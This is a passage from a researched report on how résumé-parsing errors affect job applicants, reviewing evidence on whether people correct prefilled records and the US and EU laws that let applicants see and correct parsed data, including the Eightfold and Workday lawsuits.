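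Their argument assumes that firms work down a full ranking until they fill every post. A knockout filter can reject someone at every firm, even if posts stay empty. Even where the number of jobs is fixed, a shared parser affects who goes without one, because the same misread résumé counts against the applicant at every firm. Hedden and Raghavan do note that sharing one algorithm may make problems easier to find and remove. If a vendor fixes how its parser handles two-column pages, all ten employers benefit, provided that they install the update and parse the old résumés again.

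## Whether people correct wrong information in prefilled records

No published study appears to have measured how often applicants correct a parsed résumé, or whether some groups correct more errors than others. In the most similar settings studied, people fixed many errors but left some that harmed them. In an experiment with UK taxpayers, about a third accepted a prefilled figure that raised their tax bill.

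### Evidence from job applications

A direct test would compare the value the parser entered in each field with the value the applicant submitted and with the original résumé. An applicant tracking system receives all three, so a vendor could run this test without recruiting participants. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

The figures companies do publish are mostly about people who give up. *Study: Most Job Seekers Abandon Online Job Applications* (Zielinski, 2016) cites a claim by the job site CareerBuilder that 60% of job seekers quit online applications midway because of their length or complexity. An industry source in the article says that even when software fills in the form from a résumé, candidates often face time-consuming reformatting and editing. The recruitment company Appcast reported that completion rates were almost 50% lower for applications with 50 or more questions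 than for those with 25 or fewer. In newer Appcast figures, quoted in swipejobs' *Why good candidates quit your application form*, the completion rate was 12.5% for applications that take under five minutes and 3.6% for those that take fifteen.

These are unverified figures from companies that sell recruitment services. Long applications may also be for different kinds of jobs than short ones, and none of the figures separates the work of correcting a parsed record from the work of completing the rest of the form.

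One experiment measured hiring, but the errors were the applicants' own rather than a parser's. For *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023), Emma van Inwegen and colleagues offered randomly chosen job seekers in an online labour market suggestions for fixing the spelling and grammar in their résumés. Employers were 8% more likely to hire them than job seekers who got no suggestions, according to Blumberg in *Job seekers with AI-boosted resumes more likely to be hired*. Small corrections can therefore change who gets a job. However, the software found the errors in this experiment, while most application forms leave applicants to find the parser's mistakes themselves.

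### Checking values that software extracted

The task most like checking a parsed résumé is in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which asked 2,784 people in the US to check carbon emission figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled the suggested figures, so they knew which were wrong. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one.

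Participants who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance, and sceptics caught errors more reliably than people who favoured automation. If attitudes to AI differ between groups of applicants, correction rates could differ too.

Fixing an error on an application form always takes extra work, so applicants are in the same position as the participants who did worse. But they have the advantage of knowing their own work history, so they don't have to look up each value. They also have more at stake, though the bonus result suggests that a reward doesn't guarantee careful checking.

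People may also leave a value alone because they aren't sure of the right one. *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* (2026) calls this omission bias, where a wrong change can seem more blameworthy than an existing error. An applicant who can't remember whether a job ended in May or June may accept whatever the parser entered.

Checking also takes time. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes software that drafts answers for students to review. In a pilot with 10 evaluators, reviewing and correcting an answer took 15 to 20 seconds on average. At that speed, a résumé record with 40 values would take 10 to 13 minutes, though a date is quicker to check than a written answer. The paper also reports that 85% of evaluators found correction easy, but this doesn't show that they caught the errors. The 85% can't be a share of 10 people and may be a share of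 their ratings.

### Errors that cost people money and errors that save it

Some parsing errors help the applicant, for instance by adding two years of experience. Experiments with prefilled tax returns test whether people treat helpful errors differently from harmful ones.

*Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?* (Fonseca and Grimshaw, 2015) reports an experiment in which 554 UK taxpayers completed a return for a fictitious person with two self-employment incomes. Participants kept the money left after tax and any fines, and knew they had a small chance of being audited. Some forms were prefilled with the correct total of the two incomes, while others counted one income twice or left one out. Either mistake changed the tax by about £5, compared with participants' average earnings of about £30.

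About a third of participants left the wrong figure in place, whichever way it erred:

| Prefilled income | Effect on the participant | Left the figure unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | Overpaid by about £5 | At least 28 of about 88 |
| Too low | Underpaid by about £5 | 27 of about 80 |

The group sizes are estimates from percentages and regression results in the paper. Of the 27 people who kept the figure that was too low, 12 also cheated elsewhere on the form, so some of them probably saw the error and welcomed it. This motive can't explain the 28 who overpaid. They finished the form about as quickly as people whose prefilled figure was correct, which suggests they didn't check theirs.

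Fochmann, Müller and Overesch (2018), in *Less cheating?*, found that participants in a similar experiment changed wrong figures much more often. When the prefilled income was too high, participants lowered it in 92% of cases and left it alone in 7%. When it was too low, they raised it in 67% of cases, left it alone in 6% and lowered it even further in 27%. They evidently noticed nearly all the errors but responded differently depending on whether the figure was too high or too low. On average, they declared 8% less than their true income when the form had overstated it, and 29% less when the form had understated it.

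The difference may be due to how well participants knew the right answer. Fochmann and colleagues' participants had earned the income during the experiment, while Fonseca and Grimshaw's had to add up figures from a stranger's profile. Applicants know roughly when they left a job, so they may be better at correcting dates than figures the software has calculated.

The results also suggest that a correction step will leave more errors that help applicants than errors that hurt them, at least among applicants who check. But the size of the effect may be quite different in hiring. Leaving a favorable error on a tax return saves money immediately, whereas an applicant who keeps a qualification the parser added by mistake risks discovery in an interview or background check.

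### Missing entries are harder to spot

If the parser drops the payroll supervisor's hospital job, the form shows only the bus company job, with the right title and dates. Because everything on the screen is correct, the supervisor has to remember the hospital job to notice that it is missing.

Finland introduced partly prefilled tax returns for some taxpayers before others, which let researchers compare the two groups. In *Prefilled Income Tax Returns and Tax Compliance*, Kotakorpi and Laamanen found that people who received a prefilled return claimed more of the deductions already on it and fewer of those that were not. They also reported less of the income they had to enter themselves. Self-interest could explain the missing income but not the missing deductions, which would have lowered their tax. Some people may have assumed the prefilled list was complete.

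*The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance* reports two US online experiments with consistent results. When the prefilled return omitted undocumented income such as cash tips, people complied less than those who filled in the whole return themselves. When it included an estimate of that income, they complied more. An inexact entry may therefore be better than no entry.

People may be least likely to correct omissions, which are the errors some parsers make most often. For example, most of the errors made by Bello, a commercial parser, were omissions.

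### Mistaken mismatches in E-Verify

E-Verify is a US government system that employers use to check whether new hires may legally work. It compares details from a worker's form with federal records. If they don't match, the system issues a provisional mismatch, which the worker can contest. If the worker doesn't resolve it, the finding becomes final and they can lose their job.

The official evaluation, Westat's *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* (2012), used 8.2 million cases from the 2009 fiscal year, along with quarterly data from other years. This is how often authorised workers first received a mistaken mismatch:

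| Workers | April–June 2005 | Fiscal year 2009 | April–June 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Permanent residents | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Other authorised noncitizens | 4.2% | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| All authorised noncitizens | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

The overall rate fell from 0.7% to 0.3% between 2005 and 2010, but almost all the improvement was among citizens. The ratio of the noncitizens' rate to the citizens' rate rose from 2.5 to 10. Westat attributes much of the difference in trends to changes in the checks. From late 2005, noncitizens' details also had to match a second agency's records, and from 2008 the system searched naturalisation records before flagging someone who claimed citizenship.

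USCIS, the immigration agency that runs E-Verify, said naturalised citizens were especially prone to mistaken mismatches because the two agencies' databases had no common identifying number. The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, noted that workers also get mismatches when their names differ between documents, which is more likely for foreign-born employees.

In 2009, mismatches on the name alone affected 0.4% of authorised noncitizens and 0.1% of citizens. Westat traced name problems to forms with too little room for long or compound surnames, databases that cut names short, and a manual that did not explain how to enter a person with only one name. Some dates of birth failed to match because the worker had written them in day-month order. The same names and date formats could cause errors in a résumé parser, although E-Verify compares typed records and doesn't extract data from a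 page. A larger part of the gap between noncitizens and citizens came from the system's inability to confirm a worker's status, which affected 0.6% of noncitizens and 0.1% of citizens.

### How many workers contested a mismatch

Westat could count a mismatch as mistaken only if the worker later cleared it, so it estimated how many authorised workers never cleared theirs. It assumed that employers properly informed 70% of authorised workers with mismatches, and that 92% of those informed contested successfully. On these assumptions, about 64% of mistaken mismatches were corrected.

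On those assumptions, about 34,000 authorised workers received a mistaken mismatch in 2009, and for about 12,000 of them it became final. If employers had informed everyone, only about 2,700 would have become final. Most of the 12,000 errors therefore went uncorrected because workers did not know about them, rather than because attempts to fix them failed. In 2009, workers could learn of a mismatch only from their employer (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2019).

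Later figures are consistent with this. According to the National Immigration Forum (2019), an advocacy group, workers contested 52,280 mismatches successfully and 3,485 unsuccessfully in 2017, a success rate of 94%. Another 324,149 mismatches went uncontested or unresolved. Many of those workers may not have been authorised to work, but the data can't show how many were.

The high success rates probably won't carry over to résumés. A worker with a mismatch already has a job to protect and, if properly informed, gets a notice explaining the problem. An applicant with a misread date gets no notice and may not know that the employer's software uses the date.

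### Disputes over credit reports

Credit reports are closer to parsed résumés in one respect: companies compile them from many sources, and lenders use them to make decisions that the consumer doesn't see. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), 1,001 consumers reviewed their reports from the three national agencies. Cento Law's *Highlights From FTC Recent Study On Credit Report Inaccuracy* gives the main results:

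- 26% found at least one potentially material error.
- 21% had a report changed after a dispute.
- 13% had a change in their credit score as a result.

Of the people who found an error, about four in five got something changed, but only half saw their score change. A valid correction can make no difference to a decision, as when someone fixes a misspelt street name on an application.

The study's participants had agreed to examine their reports, so the figures don't measure how many consumers would look without being asked. In a follow-up, the FTC asked 84 people with unresolved disputes what they would do next, and 42 planned to abandon them. It also checked whether removed errors came back and found two cases, about 1% of the consumers whose reports had changed. A similar check would be useful in hiring, where uploading a new résumé can overwrite an applicant's earlier corrections.

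### Language, disability, phones and time pressure

None of these studies compares how well people with different languages, disabilities or devices check a prefilled form. The E-Verify agencies simplified their letters and translated some into Spanish and other languages, but Westat did not measure whether more workers contested their mismatches afterwards. The claim by swipejobs that people on phones abandon long applications more often is plausible but unverified.

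Some applicants may miss more errors than others. An applicant using a phone can't easily see the résumé and the form at the same time. A screen reader usually presents a page as a sequence, so a blind applicant may have to remember a date while moving between the two documents. Someone who reads the form's language slowly may recognise a wrong date but miss a wrong job description. No one appears to have measured how any of these difficulties affects the number of errors left after applicants check the form.

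Evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reviews research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output too readily, and suggests that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says automation bias also appears to vary with the interface and with how accountable people are for the result. Findings from doctors or paid annotators are therefore a poor guide to how job applicants behave when they fill in one application after another.

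Groups can also differ in how many errors they need to find. Goodman, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Tax Filing*, estimated that the US government could accurately prefill only 42% to 48% of tax returns. Accuracy was higher for people who were unmarried or had fewer dependents, and it fell as income rose, so the people with the most to correct aren't always the poorest. Parsed résumés may follow a similar pattern, with more errors for people who have complicated careers.

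### What a useful correction requires

A correction can prevent a wrongful rejection only if the applicant sees the field, realises that it matters and is able to change it, and the new value reaches the screening tool.

In E-Verify, whether workers corrected a mismatch depended largely on whether they knew about it. Based on Westat's figures, about four-fifths of the uncorrected mismatches would have been resolved if employers had informed every worker. Parsed résumé records often contain fields that applicants can't see, such as calculated employment gaps.

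Applicants may notice an error without realising that the field matters. The payroll supervisor, for example, may see the wrong end date for the hospital job and dismiss it as a typing error, but would probably take more care after learning that the software uses the date to calculate experience.

Even a careful applicant can't choose a degree that the drop-down menu doesn't offer. A correction can also have no effect on screening, as when an applicant edits the form but the software grades the attached résumé.

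In an invented example, 90% of affected applicants see the wrong field, 70% of those realise it matters, 90% of those can change it, and half of the changes reach the screening tool. Only 28% of the errors are then corrected in the tool. If every applicant who saw the wrong field realised it mattered, the figure would rise to 41%. If every change reached the tool instead, it would rise to 57%. Because the gain depends on which step improves, an employer should look for the weakest step before redesigning the form.

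### Which designs have been tested

Researchers have tried several ways to make people check prefilled tax returns. Apart from the experiment on résumé writing, there seem to be no comparable tests in hiring.

| Design | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people to confirm each value | Tax experiment | Helped only when the error raised the person's tax |
| Lock the value until the person ticks a box | Fonseca and Grimshaw | Correct returns fell from about 46% to 30% |
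| Show everyone the same warning | Fonseca and Grimshaw | No clear effect |
| Show a warning only when an entry looks too low | Fonseca and Grimshaw | Declared taxable income rose 13%, but the share of correct returns did not clearly change |
| Suggest specific corrections | Résumé-writing experiment | Employers were 8% more likely to hire |
| Flag fields the parser is unsure of | None found | Unknown |
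| Show the employer's view | None found | Unknown |
| Accept structured data | None found | Unknown |

*How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance* reports the confirmation result. The result is encouraging for applicants, because the errors that confirmation reduced were the ones that hurt the person filling in the form. Confirmation would be less useful to an employer worried about invented qualifications.

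Fonseca and Grimshaw locked the prefilled income field, so participants had to tick a box to edit it and again to confirm the change. Honest participants took almost a minute longer, and fewer people filed correctly. Application forms that hide each job behind an "edit" button could have a similar effect.

General reminders have also done little outside the laboratory. In California Policy Lab's *2018 Tax Filing Season Honesty and Accuracy Nudge* (2020), a prompt on real tax returns may have slightly reduced one common error. That error occurred in less than 1% of returns, so the researchers couldn't rule out chance.

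**Flagging uncertain fields.** Some parsers, including Textkernel's, produce confidence labels that a form could display. A flag shows applicants where to look, but they may then assume that everything else is correct. Suppose applicants fix 50 of 100 errors without flags. With flags, they fix 80% of the flagged errors but only 30% of the others. If the parser flags 60 of the errors, applicants fix 60 in total. If it flags only 30, they fix 45, which is fewer than the 50 they would fix without flags.

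An employer could instead leave uncertain fields blank and require an answer. Suppose applicants enter the right date 97% of the time in a blank field and end up with the right date 99% of the time when the parser got it right. If they fix two-thirds of wrong dates, as Fonseca and Grimshaw's results roughly suggest, prefilling yields more correct dates than a blank field only when the parser is right at least 94% of the time. In Zhu and colleagues' test, Bello fell just short of that on dates, and the systems built on language models exceeded it. But blank fields require more typing, which may lead more applicants to give up.

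The form could show applicants the figures that the software calculates for employers, such as "84 months of experience" and "gap from July 2016 to June 2019". A payroll supervisor with ten years of continuous work would easily notice that these were wrong. Applicants could also notice a missing job more easily, because the total would be too low. Some applicants might change their dates to reach the minimum, so employers would still need to verify important claims.

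Applicants could upload a structured data file in which every value is already labelled, so the software wouldn't have to work out which date belongs to which job. This would remove errors caused by columns and scanned pages, but not those caused by bad normalisation. It could also widen gaps between groups if the applicants with such files were mainly those with better computers or more technical knowledge. Applicants would still need an ordinary form where they could type in the same details.

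## What the law lets applicants see and correct

In the European Union, applicants have a general right to see their parsed record and have a wrong date corrected. In the United States, their rights depend on the state and on whether software that scores applicants counts as a consumer reporting business, which courts have not yet settled. The best-known lawsuit over screening software was brought under discrimination law, but that law does not make an inaccurate record illegal in itself.

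### One wrong date, three legal questions

The parser misread the payroll supervisor's end date as June 2016 instead of June 2019, which cut the computed experience to 84 months. If the application form does not show the work history, the supervisor never sees the wrong date, and a filter that requires eight years of experience would reject the application.

The law treats three questions separately: whether the record is accurate, whether the applicant can see and contest it, and whether the process discriminates against a protected group, such as people over 40. The answers can differ, since an employer can show applicants every field and still discriminate. Most laws address only some of these questions. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires audits of outcomes but gives applicants no right to correct a record.

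### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) is a US federal law from 1970. It is best known for its rules on credit reports, but it also covers reports that outside companies supply to employers about job applicants, such as background checks. Where the Act applies, the process runs as follows:

1. The employer tells the applicant, in a separate document, that it may obtain a report, and gets written permission.
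2. The employer certifies to the reporting agency that it has done so, that it will follow the rules on rejections, and that it will not use the report to discriminate illegally.
3. The agency follows reasonable procedures to make the report as accurate as possible.
4. If the employer intends to reject the applicant because of the report, it first sends them a copy and a summary of their rights.
5. After the rejection, the employer sends another notice, which names the agency and explains how to get a free copy and dispute errors.
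6. If the applicant disputes something, the agency investigates, normally within 30 days, and corrects or deletes anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify.

These rules exist because people who don't know that a report led to their rejection can't give their side of the story, according to a Senate report quoted in Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*.

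The copy sent before rejection would help the supervisor most, because it would show the wrong date while the employer could still change its mind. But the Act doesn't set how long the employer must wait after sending the copy before rejecting the applicant, and the employer doesn't have to keep the job open during a dispute. One misread date would not necessarily break the accuracy rule, since the agency only has to follow reasonable procedures. Applicants who ask the agency for their file should get the data in it, but the Act does not require the agency to include "risk scores or predictors".

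All of this applies only if a consumer reporting agency supplied the report. An employer that parses résumés with its own software for its own use has not obtained such a report.

### Whether an applicant score is a consumer report

Eightfold AI is a California company whose software ranks applicants for employers. In December 2025 Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal. The application link contained "eightfold.ai/careers". She did not get an interview for either job, and on 20 January 2026 she and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold.

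Their case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, depends on two definitions in the FCRA. A consumer reporting agency is a business that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to supply reports to third parties. A consumer report is any communication from such an agency that bears on someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, for use in deciding whether they qualify for credit, insurance or a job.

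Kistler and Bhaumik argue that Eightfold's "Match Score" fits both definitions. Citing the company's marketing and engineering posts, they say a language model compares the résumé with the job description, while other models calculate features such as overlap in skills and whether the job is a plausible next step in the applicant's career. A final model, trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs, combines these into a score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. The plaintiffs also cite Eightfold's privacy policy as evidence that the company adds information from LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow.

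Eightfold disputes both the facts and the law. It told reporters that it does not "scrape social media and the like", according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. In a statement quoted by HR Brew (2026), it said that it uses data applicants choose to submit and data its customers authorise, and that candidates can view and correct errors. The plaintiffs reply that applicants can't see or correct anything from third-party sources. Both accounts could be partly true if candidates can edit what they submitted but can't see what the software collected or inferred.

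Eightfold argued in April 2026 that the FCRA does not cover software that analyses information from applicants for employers' internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In July it added that it does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a view closer to the plaintiffs' in its guidance on scores that outside companies supply for hiring. It said a company could count as a consumer reporting agency if it built the scores with data from sources other than the employer receiving them, such as its other customers or public websites. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in May 2025, according to FindLaw. The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) points out that the withdrawal did not change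 the statute, which the court must interpret for itself.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on Eightfold's motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by about the end of that month. A ruling for the plaintiffs would let the case continue but would not establish that Eightfold's data were wrong. Kistler complains that nobody gave her a chance to check the data, and her account of her own applications does not identify an incorrect field.

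The payroll supervisor would have a weaker case. The wrong date came from the supervisor's own résumé, and the parser extracted it for a single employer, which closely matches Eightfold's description of internal software. The case would be stronger if the vendor had combined the résumé with data from websites or other employers. Even if Kistler and Bhaumik win, the FCRA may not cover an ordinary parser that feeds an employer's own filter.

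### What the court has decided in Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges in a lawsuit that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. The plaintiffs claim discrimination, so they don't have to show that any record was inaccurate.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Mobley sued Workday, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability |
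| January 2024 | The court dismissed the complaint but let Mobley revise it, because he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency |
| July 2024 | The court allowed the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent |
| May 2025 | Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age claims |
| March 2026 | Lin ruled that the federal age law's protection against disparate impact covers job applicants, but dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim |
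| June 2026 | Lin let revised versions of those claims proceed |
| July 2026 | The court refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately |

The law firm Proskauer summarizes the 2024 rulings. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), believes the May 2025 decision was the first in the US to approve a collective action over age discrimination by AI in hiring. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists the July 2026 decision on the appeal.

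The June 2026 decision extends the possible reach of California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the plaintiffs allege Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. Lin held that these allegations were enough for claims under the state's employment discrimination law, even where the applicants live elsewhere. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools in its own hiring, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add either one.

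No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a court decides whether the plaintiffs would have a legal claim if everything they alleged were true, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology looks only at job qualifications. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that, according to court filings, 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's software. This widely repeated figure doesn't show how many of those rejections were wrong or involved AI.

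Parsing errors do not appear in the published summaries of the rulings. The closest allegation is from one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who claims that the tools screen people out for signs of illness, such as medical leave. According to HR Dive (2026), the amended complaint also lists interruptions in employment among the data the tools use. Software that marks people down for gaps could penalise both Hughes and the payroll supervisor, but Hughes claims that the tools treat gaps as a sign of disability, whereas the supervisor has no actual gap.

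A discrimination claim could still rest on parsing errors if they excluded one group more than others. In US law, disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. Suppose a parser gets 2% of end dates wrong, independently of one another. An applicant with three past jobs has a 6% chance of at least one wrong end date, and an applicant with ten has an 18% chance. Older applicants tend to have had more jobs, so they could have more errors. But those errors may be less likely to exclude them, because someone with 25 years in payroll would still meet an eight-year minimum if the parser missed three of those years.

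The supervisor would therefore need the parser's error rates by age across many applicants, and a lawsuit may be one way to get them. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in the Workday case held that attorney-client privilege may protect bias tests prepared at a lawyer's direction but not the underlying facts about how the tools perform. Plaintiffs who alleged parsing errors could ask for those facts, although the public might never see them.

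The type of filter may also matter. Epstein Becker Green reads the rulings as creating a risk for tools that score, rank or filter applicants, rather than for tools that only apply an employer's fixed requirements. The supervisor failed a fixed requirement because the filter, which worked as the employer intended, received the wrong date.

### Colorado replaced its law before it took effect

Colorado's 2024 act on artificial intelligence would have let people who received an adverse decision correct wrong personal data that the system had used and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. But the state delayed the act, and a federal court suspended enforcement in April 2026 after the AI company xAI sued. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

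Epstein Becker Green describes the replacement as a narrower law focused on notice and disclosure, without the earlier requirements for risk management programmes and annual impact assessments. Whether the new law would help the supervisor depends on whether it kept the rights to correction and human review, which the firm's overview does not cover. A notice that the employer used automated technology would not reveal the wrong date unless it also disclosed the data behind the decision.

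Colorado proposed detailed rules in August 2026 and accepted comments until 26 October. The xAI lawsuit is still pending, and the company may challenge the replacement after the state adopts final rules. Applicants can't rely on the state's general privacy law instead, because its definition of a consumer excludes people acting as job applicants.

Some other states' laws would do little about a misread date. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. A Texas law that took effect at the same time prohibits using AI with intent to discriminate, so an accidental parsing error would not violate it.

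### California's privacy law offers a way to correct the date

The California Consumer Privacy Act has covered job applicants since 2023. It applies to larger for-profit businesses and some others that handle a lot of personal data. Applicants who live in California can ask such an employer for the personal information it holds about them and ask it to correct anything inaccurate. They could use the original résumé as evidence. An employer that accepts the correction must also tell its service providers to correct their copies, which could include the vendor of its applicant tracking system.

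The employer can refuse to correct the date if it reasonably concludes that the information it holds is probably accurate, which would be hard to argue when the résumé gives June 2019. But the employer doesn't have to reconsider the application even if it corrects the date.

From 1 January 2027, further privacy rules will apply to technology that replaces or nearly replaces human judgement in important decisions such as hiring. Employers will have to notify applicants before using it and explain on request how it contributed to a decision. Applicants will also have a right to opt out, with exceptions. An employer does not have to offer the opt-out if applicants can appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. Nor is it required for some tools that assess people's ability to do the job, provided the tools work as intended and do not discriminate illegally.

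These rules would probably cover the supervisor's automatic rejection, since no person reviewed it. They might not apply if a recruiter with real authority to decide had looked at the record, even if the recruiter relied on the same wrong date.

Since October 2025, California's employment discrimination rules have expressly covered automated systems that make or assist hiring decisions. Agencies can consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, and vendors may count as the employer's agents, as the law firm Holland & Hart notes. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years, so a wrong date should still be available as evidence if the supervisor sues. The rules do not give applicants a right to correct the data. In August 2026 the state legislature passed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", but it concerns firing and discipline and would not help a rejected applicant.

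### The right to correction in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the parsed record however the employer produced it. The accuracy duty in Article 5 requires employers to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay, even if nobody complains. The supervisor can also use four more specific rights:

- **Access.** Under Article 15, the supervisor can get a copy of the personal data, including the parsed dates and the computed total of 84 months.
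- **Rectification.** Under Article 16, the supervisor can have the wrong date corrected. Article 19 then requires the employer to pass the correction on to anyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.
- **Restriction.** Under Article 18, the supervisor can ask the employer to stop using the disputed date while it checks.
- **Review of automated decisions.** Article 22 restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. Where an exception allows them on the basis of a contract or explicit consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

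The supervisor can prove when a job ended, but a score is harder to correct because it is partly a judgement. In its 2017 *Nowak* decision, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam were personal data, but that a candidate could not use the right to rectification to change wrong answers. By analogy, the supervisor could correct the date and ask the employer to recalculate the experience, but could not demand a higher score just because the employer had undervalued payroll work.

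Article 22 would probably cover the supervisor's rejection, because a filter made the decision alone. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision. It is less clear whether Article 22 applies when a recruiter makes the final decision. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. Article 22 might therefore still apply if a recruiter rejects everyone below a certain grade.

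### Why the AI Act may not cover a parser

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their risk. It lists software for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, including software that analyses and filters applications or evaluates candidates. Developers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Employers must tell applicants that the system is in use and assign competent people to oversee it.

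A parser may be exempt from these requirements. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and its preamble gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which is essentially what a parser does. The exemption does not apply to profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. A parser that only copies dates might therefore be exempt, while one that calculates a management score, as Textkernel's does, might not be. If a vendor sells the parser as part of a screening system, the requirements would apply to that system.

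The AI Act doesn't give people a right to correct a record, but Article 86 lets them ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation could show an applicant that the software had counted too few months of experience, and the applicant could then use the GDPR to correct the date that caused the error.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these recruitment requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so employers need to check the amended text before relying on either date. A separate proposal from the same month would reword Article 22 of the GDPR.

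### Whether a correction would come in time

Under most of these laws, the applicant must act first and the employer has weeks to respond, so an applicant can get a correction and still miss out on the job.

| Law | How the supervisor could find the wrong date | Usual time limit for a response |
|---|---|---|
| FCRA, if it applies | The employer sends a copy of the report before rejecting the application | 30 days to investigate a dispute |
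| California's privacy law | The supervisor asks for the data | 45 days, or 90 with an extension |
| GDPR | The supervisor asks for the data | One month, or three with an extension |

Suppose the supervisor lives in Germany and asks for the data on the day of the rejection. The employer can take a month to send the record and another month to correct the date. If it takes both months and fills the job within six weeks, the correction can help only with later applications, and only if the employer keeps the corrected record.

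The FCRA is the only law in the table that would require the employer to show the supervisor the record before the rejection, even without a request, but it is also the law least likely to cover a date that a parser took from the supervisor's own résumé.
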